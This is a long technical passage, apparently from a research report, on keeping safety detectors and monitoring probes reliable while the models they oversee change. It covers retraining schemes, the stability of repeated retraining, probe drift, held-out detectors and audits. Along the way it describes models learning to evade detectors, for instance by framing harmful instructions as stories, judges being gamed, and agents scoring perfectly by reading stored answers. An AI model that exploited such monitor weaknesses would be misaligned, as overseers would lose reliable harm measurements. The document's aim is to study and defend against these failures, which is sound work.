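Under periodic retraining, the developer pauses and has people label a random sample of 2,000 of the newest replies, and they find about 44 harmful ones. The developer adds the labelled replies to the training data, retrains the detector, tests it on other labelled replies, and trains the dialogue model against the new version. If the new detector catches three quarters of the harm that the old one missed, the number of harmful replies falls from 220 to about 55. The next 2,000 labelled replies then include only about 11 harmful ones, and the 2,000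 after that about three. Each round costs the same but gives the detector fewer new harmful examples to learn from.

Under joint training, the model generates a batch of replies, the detector scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model. The system then labels some of these replies and updates the detector before the next batch. People can't label replies that fast, so the labels usually come from a program, other language models or the detector's own classifications. The 220 harmful replies will become rarer only if that source labels them harmful.

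### Keeping the detector fixed

The best argument for a fixed detector is that developers can test it thoroughly once and know that any later change in its verdicts comes from the replies. A fixed detector also needs no new labels, and it can produce real improvements, as in most of the Jev experiments.

According to *LiSA* (2026), developers usually specify the detectors that guard live systems before deployment and change them little afterwards. Failures in use are sparse, and developers learn of them through occasional user reports, which are a poor basis for repeated retraining. LiSA keeps the original detector and organises the reports into reusable guidance that supplements it. This can correct only the mistakes that someone reports, and users who wanted a harmful reply have no reason to report it.

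A fixed detector becomes outdated when replies start to differ from those its developers tested it on. Changes in the dialogue model can cause this shift, but so can an attacker, a second language model that many safety-training methods train to draw harmful replies from the dialogue model with its prompts. The attacker is rewarded when the detector flags a reply, so false positives can increase its reward, while the dialogue model benefits from false negatives.

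*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an attacker that was rewarded only for attack success. Its reward kept rising while its prompts gradually lost the harmful request. One request asked for a social security number, but the attacker's version contained only rules for formatting the reply. The detector still gave high scores to prompts that didn't reliably produce harm, so a developer who trusted it would have counted them as successful attacks.

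### Retraining on new human labels

Researchers were retraining dialogue-safety detectors in rounds before chatbots became widely used. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues built a classifier for offensive language, asked people to write messages that fooled it, added those messages to the training data and repeated. The new messages had less profanity than existing datasets and were offensive because of figurative language, negation or facts about the world, which the classifiers of the time handled badly. Classifiers trained on these messages were harder to fool.

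Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers provoked chatbots, and the dialogues were published in 2021 as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The crowdworkers targeted the chatbot instead of the classifier, so the harmful replies came from real chatbots. In Sun and colleagues' later test on context-sensitive replies, the two classifiers had similar recall, but Xu and colleagues' classifier raised fewer false alarms. Training on real chatbot replies may have helped, though the classifiers differed in other ways. Neither classifier did well, which suggests that several rounds against one kind of attack offer limited protection against another kind of harm.

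*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a similar loop. Its classifier had to catch story continuations in which someone gets injured, and the goal was to avoid even a single serious failure. People wrote attacks unaided, a program paraphrased earlier successful attacks, and people rewrote text with a software tool. Training the classifier on these attacks did not reduce its performance on ordinary text. But the method can remove serious failures only if the attacks cover the kinds of text that cause them, and people trying to fool a classifier may not think of the replies that a language model finds under optimisation pressure.

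Collecting labels on the trained model's own replies addresses this gap. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 with preference models, also called reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), credit them with the first use of this scheme in repeated rounds. The Anthropic team's preference models had been unreliable among high-scoring replies, which the team attributed to a shortage of labelled examples. Labelling the latest model's replies supplied more of these examples. In each round, the team restarted the dialogue model from the same early version.

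Wolf and colleagues tested how well such a scheme controls over-optimisation by running four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, the model wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 general instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges, chose the better reply in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, then optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

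In the first round, quality as judged by the large reward model collapsed once the language model moved far from its starting point, at a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, quality stayed above zero even at high KL, if the language model restarted from its original version each round. The scores of the small and large reward models also moved closer together with each round. The gains were small after the third round, however, and some over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers used. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a chatbot and an attacker trained against each other. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and little changed after about the fourth.

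Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the labels. Training the reward model on all labels collected so far worked best. Training on a fixed-size sample from every round was only slightly better than training on the newest labels alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its age. They also tried averaging the parameters or the scores of reward models from different rounds. This gave no clear benefit over using the latest model when the reward models were small, but larger ones gained more from being combined.

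The choice of starting model mattered even more. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average quality score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had made its replies less varied, so the training algorithm had few better ones to reinforce. Starting partway between the old and new models improved results steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs. A better detector may therefore not repair a model that has already learned to exploit the old one, and developers may have to return to an earlier version of the model.

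These results come from small models and general instructions. The simulated labels were also more consistent than human labels for harm, because annotators often disagree about what is harmful. In a real project, noisy labels could slow the improvement or cause the detector to learn mistakes.

Developers can get part of the benefit without new labels by giving more weight to old replies that resemble the current model's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each labelled reply by:

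current model's probability of the reply / original model's probability of the reply

The reward model can be retrained on the same labelled replies, weighted by how likely the current model is to give each one compared with the original model. A reply that is now five times as likely counts five times as much. Repeating this at intervals during training improved results on summarisation and chat. But reweighting can't add kinds of harm that the labelled data never contained, and a detector is most likely to miss those.

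Retraining can also make a detector forget older kinds of harmful replies if developers train it only on the newest ones. The dialogue model can then earn reward by returning to the older kinds. *DACE* (2026) deals with the same problem in chatbots by mixing old attacks that had threatened the chatbot into each batch of new ones. The equivalent for a detector is to keep the old labelled replies in the training data, which also worked best for Wolf and colleagues' reward models.

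### Updating both at once

Joint training is appealing because a detector that updates at every step could correct an error before the model gains much reward from exploiting it. With periodic retraining, the model can keep exploiting the error until the next round.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested updating the two together on mathematics problems. Their reward model receives the problem, the reference answer and a proposed solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. Each training step has two stages. In the first, the language model writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the language model. The second stage updates the reward model. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, compares the final answers with the reference answer, and the system picks one solution that the program accepts. A helper model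 rewrites this solution to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the answer no longer matches. The reward model then trains to score the correct solution above the altered one.

The outside labels therefore come from Math-Verify, a program that checks solutions against reference answers and that neither model can change. Math-Verify often rejects correct solutions in unusual formats. On one test set, it accepted only 345 of 549 correct solutions, a recall of 63%. But only 15 of the 360 solutions it accepted were wrong, so it is a reliable source of correct examples.

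The table gives accuracy on MATH500, one of five test sets:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.1% | 34.9% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.6% | 34.2% |

With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120 of training, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1. By the final evaluation, accuracy had fallen to 29.7%. This happened even though the reward model had the correct answer in its input. When Qwen and the reward model were updated together, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

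Hong and colleagues also tracked the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled solutions. It stayed near 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the 89.4% of the version that failed badly when kept fixed. Here too, accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict whether a language model would exploit the reward model.

Math-Verify alone did almost as well as joint training, so most of the improvement was available from the outside labels. Joint training mainly made a learned reward model safe to use. Harm detection has no equivalent of Math-Verify. If developers had a program that could confirm with 96% precision that a reply was harmless, they would have much less need for a detector.

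*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to chatbot safety. It alternates between training an attacker, a chatbot and a detector, which all start from the same base model. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to make them more effective. The chatbot's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a simple refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply, according to the current detector. The detector then trains on these prompts and replies. Its labels come from other language models, which first vote on whether each reply is safe and then judge whether it is useful.

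After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the largest chatbot (14 billion parameters) fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, two public safety tests. The chatbot's scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. The detectors' accuracy on 3,000 test replies also rose, from 48.2% to 56.2% for the smallest detector, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the middle one and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the largest.

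The chatbots probably did become safer, but the study does not isolate the effect of updating the detector, because Tan and colleagues did not run a version in which only the detector stayed fixed. The largest detector also had little room to improve. Its test replies came from a standard Qwen3-8B model rather than the chatbots in training, and the researchers kept only replies on which two automated labelling methods agreed. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of the detector's recall on the newest replies from a model trained against it. Tan and colleagues warn that the detector's errors may grow over repeated rounds, and they recommend outside checks for high-stakes uses.

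Other work on "co-evolution" in chatbot safety mostly concerns the attacker and the chatbot. *MAGIC* (2026) trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains both together, with a separate verifier supplying the reward, and found 17.8% more varied attacks than when training an attacker against an unchanging chatbot. Both papers provide good reasons to keep changing the prompts, but no evidence about changing the detector.

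### Agreement without less harm

Joint training is riskiest when the models being trained also produce the labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a general-purpose method of this kind. The language model trains on the reward model's preferences, and the reward model then trains on pairs of replies from before and after that update, with the later reply labeled as better. The method needs no outside feedback, and the paper reports better results from updating the reward model along with the language model.

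The same assumption could fail badly when applied to harm. Suppose the language model has learned to get dangerous instructions past the detector by presenting them as a story. The update would label the story as an improvement on the earlier reply, and the detector would learn to prefer it. The detector and the language model would then agree more often, while the amount of harm stayed the same or grew.

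Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Getting the detector's training labels from other language models, as Tan and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, a detector trained on GPT-4o mini's labels would have treated every confident miss found in the Jev audit as harmless.

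Some methods adapt the reward model by changing its inputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the language model's internal states, so that its scores can adjust as the language model changes during training. This may help with distribution shift, but the internal states don't come with labels showing whether a new kind of reply is harmful.

### When repeated retraining settles

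Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied feedback of this kind in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which concerns predictors that change the data on which they are later judged. Here the predictor is the detector, and the data are the replies of a dialogue model trained against it. Let E(A, B) be the error of detector A on the replies of a model trained against detector B. Two definitions follow:

- Detector D is stable if E(D, D) ≤ E(A, D) for every alternative detector A.
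- Detector D is optimal if E(D, D) ≤ E(A, A) for every alternative detector A.

A stable detector is the best one for the replies that its own use has produced, so retraining on them gives the same detector back. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this a fixed point of retraining. An optimal detector has the lowest error after the dialogue model has adapted to it. The next table, with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two can be. It gives missed harm as a share of all replies for two detectors:

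| Dialogue model trained against | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 3% |
| Detector B | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Detector A misses less than B on either model's replies, so a developer who always picks the best detector for the latest replies will choose A and keep it. Missed harm then settles at 2%, whereas it would have been 0.5% if the developer had kept B. This could happen if A is more accurate on any set of replies but easy to evade, while B is cruder but covers so many forms of harm that training against it makes the model safer rather than better at evasion. Retraining leads to A because each round compares the detectors on existing replies, not on the replies the model would give after training against each one.

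Repeated retraining settles only if the model responds weakly enough to each new detector. Suppose a model writes 60% of its harmful replies as stories, and a retrained detector divides its attention between stories and plain instructions in the same proportions as the latest harmful replies. When the detector's attention is evenly split, neither form gives the model an advantage. If the model's share of stories moves five points to the other side of 50% for every ten points the detector's attention to stories is above or below 50%, the share goes from 60% to 45%, 52.5%, 48.8% and 50.6%, and it settles at 50%. If it moves twelve points instead, the share goes from 60% to 38%, 64%, 33% and 71%, and the detector keeps shifting its attention between the two forms.

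Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the data respond mildly enough to a change in the predictor and the predictor's training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards enough to have one clear minimum. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal predictors are close together. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so these proofs guarantee nothing for guard models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that without such conditions, a single stable predictor may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. The paper therefore extends stability to mixtures, in which the operator draws a predictor at random from several. If the operator in the example chose at random between a story detector and an instruction detector, the model would gain no lasting advantage by switching form.

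None of the experiments described above showed clear cycling. Wolf and colleagues raise it as a possibility, but their reward models improved steadily over four rounds when the language model restarted from its original version each time. Restarting the model and keeping the old labels both make cycling less likely, because neither the model nor the detector then depends only on the latest round.

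The source of the labels also affects stability. A detector retrained only on its own verdicts has zero error on those labels, so every detector counts as stable, however much harm it misses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a related result for generative models trained partly on their own output, where retraining converges if the share of data from earlier versions is small enough. Convergence alone is not evidence that a detector works, and both cases are reasons to keep a steady supply of outside labels.

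### Detectors that read the model's internal representations

Some detectors, called probes, classify a dialogue model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is often a simple linear classifier, so it takes far less compute to run than a separate guard model. But updating the dialogue model can change its activations for identical text, so a fixed probe can become less accurate even if the conversations stay the same.

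Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and tested them again, unchanged, after routine updates to the models. Quantisation stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. The figures cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update:

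| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Probes for harmful prompts had a large drop in 36% of cases, and their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. Large drops were most common in probes for private information (57%) and least common in probes that separated dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes (8%). Most of the tests used prompts, but probes that read replies lost about as much or more. None of these updates trained the model to evade the probe, so ordinary maintenance alone can cause these drops.

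New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information the probes needed had mostly survived in a different form. Duan also repaired old probes without using labels, by running the same text through both versions of a model and learning a mapping between the two sets of activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lower standard than many developers would want for a safety detector.

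A probe can also fail when its AUROC hardly changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released successor. In the worst of 18 tests, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any test. The update had raised the scores of both harmless and harmful prompts, which preserved their order but pushed many harmless ones over the threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first group of updates. In the second group, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by at least half in one. The groups differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so the study doesn't show which caused the difference.

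If a probe used as a grader drifted this far, the measured harm rate would change greatly even if the true rate stayed the same. With a true rate of 1% and recall unchanged at 90%, the measured rate would rise from 1.9% to 15.9%.

The threshold is easy to repair. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold until the detector again flagged 1% of them. This restored the false positive rate in all nine tests of the first group without new labels. To check whether recall has changed, developers also need labelled harmful examples.

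*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more severe failure. Adding noise to the representations that a toxicity classifier reads lowered its AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with high confidence. But the noise was simulated and did not come from a real update. Although the paper describes the change as about one degree, its formula for random noise implies roughly 30 degrees. The results on real updates from Duan and from Shire and Kim are a better guide to what developers should expect.

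*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by describing each input by its relation to a set of reference examples, called anchors, instead of by its raw activations. If an update shifts the input and the anchors together, their relation may stay nearly the same. According to Shire and Kim, probes built on shared anchors lost less AUROC after updates. Developers should still check the threshold, because Shire and Kim's results also show that a probe can keep its AUROC while flagging fifteen times as many harmless prompts.

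## How can safety scores stay comparable when the model and the detector both change?

Suppose a developer publishes a harm rate of 3% for the dialogue model it released in January and 4% for the one it released in July. It also replaced its detector in between. The new model may be more harmful, or the new detector may flag more replies. The developer can distinguish between these explanations only if part of the measurement stayed the same and someone has checked that this part still works.

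### Three instruments

The most workable arrangement gives different jobs to different instruments:

| Instrument | When it changes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training detector | Whenever the developer finds new misses | Rewards, filtering and choice of training data |
| Held-out detector | Only at the end of a stated period, such as a year | Comparing models on large numbers of replies |
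| Human audit | New replies each time, same policy and instructions | Measuring what both detectors get wrong on current replies |

A held-out detector can score 100,000 replies from every model on the same scale, but its recall can still fall when a new model writes differently. The human audit can reveal this, but it can't replace the detector because people can't read enough replies to compare dozens of checkpoints.

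A detector is fixed only if everything between the reply and the verdict stays the same, including the detector's instructions, its threshold, its token limit and the software that reads its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The rater stopped returning ratings, and the software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

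A token limit can cause a similar failure. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested three models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid safety score in 100 attempts. If the software treats an empty answer as a low score, the measured harm rate drops to zero with no visible error.

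Developers have less control over a detector that another company hosts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and another version became unavailable during the study. Once Perspective API shuts down, nobody will be able to score a new model's replies with it. A held-out detector with downloadable weights is therefore safer. If a developer must use a hosted one, it should request a specific version and save the replies it scores, so that a successor can score them too.

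### How a held-out detector leaks into training

A detector can influence a model without supplying a reward if developers use its scores to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 2%. The held-out detector's reported rates also average 2%, but they vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points because of sampling and small differences in recall. The lowest of the 20 reported rates will typically be about 1.6%. A developer who releases that checkpoint and publishes its score will understate harm by about a fifth.

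Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes the error from lucky sampling but not the error from low recall, because that checkpoint does produce more of the harm that the detector misses. The developer can avoid the recall error by choosing checkpoints with one detector and publishing the score from another, or by having people audit the chosen checkpoint.

Tuning a chatbot's instructions creates the same problem, especially if whoever writes them can read the failed cases. Wahi's system splits each set of test cases once and returns only the pass rate on the held-out part. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. Wahi takes this as good evidence that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar cases, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the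 result by one case. Most of the other holdouts had between four and eight cases.

Developers learn a little about a holdout each time they check a score on it, even if they see only the pass rate. A developer who tries 50 versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the best held-out score has tuned the prompt on the holdout. Feedback from a grader reveals more than a pass rate does. Wahi lets a model revise a rejected draft up to three times with the grader's objections in its context, and warns that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that grader better. These observations come from contract review and code assessment, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

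Wahi also plants test cases that no system could pass legitimately, so a perfect score reveals a leak. In one incident, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, although their true pass rate was 68%. A developer could adapt this idea for harm detectors by deliberately mislabelling a few obvious replies in a private test set and excluding them from the score. A detector that reproduced all the wrong labels would probably have been trained on the test set.

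Shared training data can compromise a held-out detector even if nobody consults it, which makes the problem harder to notice. If both detectors learned from the same labels, a model that exploits an error in one will often exploit the same error in the other. In an early experiment, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reduced this overlap by splitting a collection of human preferences in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They used the "train" preference model as the reward for dialogue models and scored the results with the "test" one.

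The train and test preference models, which were trained on different comparisons, agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave higher average scores than the test model, so some of the reward no longer carried over to the test model. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

Splitting the data between two preference models can reveal that a dialogue model has exploited peculiarities of one half, but not errors common to both. Both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers under the same instructions. If those workers tended to overlook dangerous medical advice, both preference models would probably fail to penalize it, and their scores would stay close together while the advice got worse.

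### Two models and two detectors

When a detector does have to change, the developer can run both versions on both models, using the same prompts and settings. In this invented example, the old detector supplied the reward when the developer trained the new model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old detector | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Flagged by the new detector | 5.0% | 4.0% |

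Both detectors flag a smaller share of the new model's replies than of the old model's, with the old detector's figure falling by half and the new detector's by a fifth. But if the developer publishes only the current detector's figure with each release, readers will compare 3.0% with 4.0% and conclude that harm rose by a third.

That gap suggests that the model adapted to the old detector, but the four figures would also fit a new detector that is less accurate than the old one. The next table gives one set of error rates for each explanation, with arrows running from the old model to the new one. Both sets reproduce all four figures and assume that the old detector raises no false alarms.

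| | The new detector is less accurate | The model adapted to the old detector |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 3.3% → 1.7% | 5.0% → 4.0% |
| Old detector's recall | 90% → 90% | 60% → 37.5% |
| Harm the old detector misses, as a share of all replies | 0.3% → 0.2% | 2.0% → 2.5% |
| New detector's recall | 63% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| New detector's false positive rate | 3% → 3% | 0% → 0% |

If the new detector is less accurate than the one it replaced, harm did halve. If the model adapted to the old detector, harm fell by only a fifth, and the old detector now misses more harm than before, which is called escape.

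The developer can distinguish the two explanations by having people label a few of the new model's replies that the old detector passed and the new detector flagged. If the model adapted, every one of these replies is harmful. If the new detector is less accurate and the two detectors' errors are independent, only about one in 30 is. Fifty labels would be plenty to tell these extremes apart. Real results will usually fall between them, so the developer should also label the same group of replies from the old model to find out whether the harmful part has grown.

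### Rechecking a detector after a change

Lee, Moon and colleagues, who trained chatbots with the commercial detector Jev, propose a rule for how much to recheck when a detector changes. Their full procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the question that the detector answers and the confidence threshold.
2. Test the detector on replies with human labels, and find out whether its confident errors are mostly misses or false alarms.
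3. Train a dialogue model with the detector, and use reference detectors outside the reward to measure whether the amount of missed harm changes.
4. Have people label replies from the end of training.

After a version update, a developer repeats the tests on labelled replies, checks that the old threshold still meets the requirements, and measures missed harm again in training runs that use the new version. After switching to a different detector, the developer repeats all four stages.

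The threshold decides which of Jev's verdicts count as confident enough to skip a second judge. The researchers chose 0.93, the lowest confidence level at which at least 95% of confident verdicts were right on 100 labelled replies. When Jev's maker released a new version, 0.93 still met this standard, with 97.3% of confident verdicts right. Repeating the selection would have lowered the threshold to 0.86, but only because of one or two of the 100 replies. More verdicts would then have skipped the second judge based on a chance result. Keeping 0.93 also keeps the definition of a "confident miss" the same before and after the update.

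The researchers then rescored all 4,324 of their labelled test items with the new version, which cost 14 cents. The two versions classified 98.2% to 99.3% of items the same way, depending on the dataset. The number of confident misses hardly changed, so the update did not fix the detector's main weakness.

High agreement is less reassuring when harm is rare. If a detector flags 3% of replies and a new version changes the verdict on 1% of all replies, the reported rate could end up anywhere from 2% to 4%. Developers should therefore report how many verdicts changed in each direction. The rule has also had little testing. The study covers one version change, and only the threshold rule was fixed in advance, while the other criteria came from the results. The two versions were also used to train different dialogue models, so the training results can't isolate the effect of the update.

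Other updates have been much more disruptive. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three open models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average, but it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

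Zhang and Yang recommend different responses depending on how a new judge changes the scores. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the developer can recalibrate the scale. If the order of the items has changed by more than the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation, the developer should rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. If most items now get the same score, the developer shouldn't use the new judge for that task. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a well-chosen set of items are enough to tell which case applies, though they settled the exact cut-offs after seeing some of the data.

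A single correction applied to every score can't make scores comparable again if the detector now ranks items differently. On Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion from old scores to new ones accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. A single correction would also fail for a harm detector that became stricter about medical advice and more lenient about fiction. Any threshold that restored its old overall flag rate would still flag different replies, and a dialogue model that tells many stories would look safer than before. Comparability also has to be checked on the kind of material being scored. Mistral-Small 3.2 could still tell good from bad in code reviews, so a test on code would have missed its failure on proposals.

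### Choosing a held-out detector

A held-out detector should have a different base model from the training detector, different training data and labels from a different source. None of this guarantees that it makes different mistakes, so the developer should test for shared misses directly. The test needs a set of replies that people have labelled harmful, and the number of misses the two detectors would share if their errors were independent is:

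expected shared misses = training detector's misses × held-out detector's misses / harmful replies

For Jev and Llama Guard 3, this gives 30 × 29 / 267, or about three shared misses, far fewer than the actual 15. Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of the harmful replies Jev caught but 50% of those Jev missed.

A held-out detector's recall on the harm that the training detector, Jev, misses matters more than its overall recall, because training against Jev mostly removes the harm that Jev catches. If the remaining harm resembled Jev's original misses, Llama Guard 3's recall on it would be closer to 50% than to its overall 89%. A held-out detector that catches 80% of all harm and 70% of the training detector's misses is therefore more useful than one that catches 90% and 40%, as long as its false positive rate is no higher.

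General-purpose models may not be much more independent. Lee, Moon and colleagues cite work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which small, fast language models repeated more than 85% of the most confident errors of detectors like Jev. Lee, Moon and colleagues use a main reference detector and a second one. If missed harm rises significantly on the main detector, they count it as escape, and the developer should then try another detector or another form of reward. If the main result is inconclusive, or if only the second detector shows a significant rise, people audit the run. The second detector was useful in one of the WildGuard runs, where only it showed a significant rise. This rule will lead to some unnecessary audits, but those are less harmful than missing an escape.

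### Fixed anchors and fresh prompts

Developers can keep two kinds of test material fixed. They can run the detector on anchor replies, which are stored texts with human labels, to see whether it has changed. They can also give every new dialogue model the same requests, called anchor prompts, to compare the models.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a stream of chatbot evaluations in which the current judge rescored an anchor at regular intervals. The anchors were stored replies that people had already rated. Changes to the chatbot can't affect stored replies, so a shift in the anchors' scores has to come from the judge. When Li switched the judge to a different Gemini model partway through the stream, rescoring one of 200 anchors for every five new items revealed the switch in all 60 runs, but rescoring one of 50 anchors for every 20 new items revealed it in only four.

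Too few anchors can also lead a team to blame the wrong component. When Li made the judge harsher, falling scores set off the quality alarm before the sparse anchors had provided enough evidence, and in 48 of 60 runs the change was wrongly attributed to the chatbot. These experiments concerned general quality ratings, not harm. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports better results from a small set of 20 essays, which caught four of the five shifts in its tests when rescored on a schedule.

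A change may still be larger or smaller on the anchors than elsewhere. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as judges, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the larger pool. The anchors showed the direction of the change, but a correction based on them would have been too small for the larger pool.

A more serious limit of anchors for harm detection is that they can't reveal a drop in the detector's recall on current replies. A frozen detector will always give the stored replies the same scores, even if a new dialogue model has learned to write harmful replies that the detector misses. Stable anchor scores therefore show only that the detector hasn't changed.

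Anchor prompts also become less reliable over time because they leak into training data and developers tune models on them. Developers can address this by replacing some of the prompts each period and testing both the old and new models on the fresh ones. For example, if the flag rate falls from 3.0% to 1.5% on the fixed prompts, and the new model's rate on fresh prompts is 2.4%, the old model's rate on those fresh prompts shows how much of the improvement carries over. If the old model's rate is 4.8%, the fresh prompts are harder, but the rate still halves on both sets. If it is 3.0%, the improvement is much smaller on fresh prompts.

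The labels on anchor replies can also become outdated. Li notes that when people's standards have changed, a disagreement between the judge and the anchors is weaker evidence that the judge is faulty, and recommends refreshing the anchor set periodically. If a company changes its harm policy, it should relabel the old anchors under the new policy and report results under both policies for one period, so readers can separate the effect of the policy from any change in the model.

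### Where to spend human labels

Reading flagged replies measures only precision, so most of the human labels should go to replies that passed. An evaluator with 1,000 labels could reasonably draw 500 replies at random from the model's whole output, 300 from those that the training detector passed and the held-out detector flagged, and 200 from those that both passed. The random sample gives an estimate of the harm rate that doesn't depend on either detector. The sample of 300 covers replies where missed harm is most likely, and the sample of 200 can uncover harm that neither detector would reveal. The evaluator has to weight the results from these two samples by the size of the group each was drawn from.

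The group of replies that both detectors pass is usually very large, and most of it is of little interest. In the Jev audit, 94.5% of it consisted of refusals. A simple random sample of 98 replies would have included only about five non-refusals, so Lee, Moon and colleagues sampled 83 non-refusals and 15 refusals, then weighted the results back to their true shares. This works only if the replies classed as refusals refuse throughout. Many of the suspect replies in the WildGuard runs opened with a refusal but did not keep refusing, so sorting by first sentence would have put them among the refusals, the group this method samples most lightly.

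Human standards can drift between audits, just as detectors can. The same people should label replies from the old and new models together, in random order, without knowing which model wrote a reply or how the detectors scored it. The batch should also include some replies from the previous audit. If labellers called 4% of these repeated replies harmful in January and 5% in July, their interpretation of the policy has shifted, and a one-point rise in the new model's rate may reflect that shift rather than a change in the model's behaviour.

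### What drift alarms detect

Between audits, an operator can run an automatic alarm on the detector's scores. Leong tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set of scores from harmless inputs. It calculates the share of each set that falls below each possible cut-off, and goes off when the largest difference between the sets exceeds a limit.

In 694 of 800 test runs (87%), the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 inputs on average to go off. But the change was drastic, with each stream switching from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The same alarm would go off if the detector had started making mistakes or if it was correctly giving high scores to a sudden increase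 in harmful requests.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the alarm went off reliably only when about 20% of inputs had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of inputs, but only after about 930 inputs. If the rate of harm doubled from 1% to 2%, only 1% of inputs would be affected. And if a model's harmful replies began to score 0.05 instead of 0.90, the overall score distribution would shift in the same direction as it would after a real improvement.

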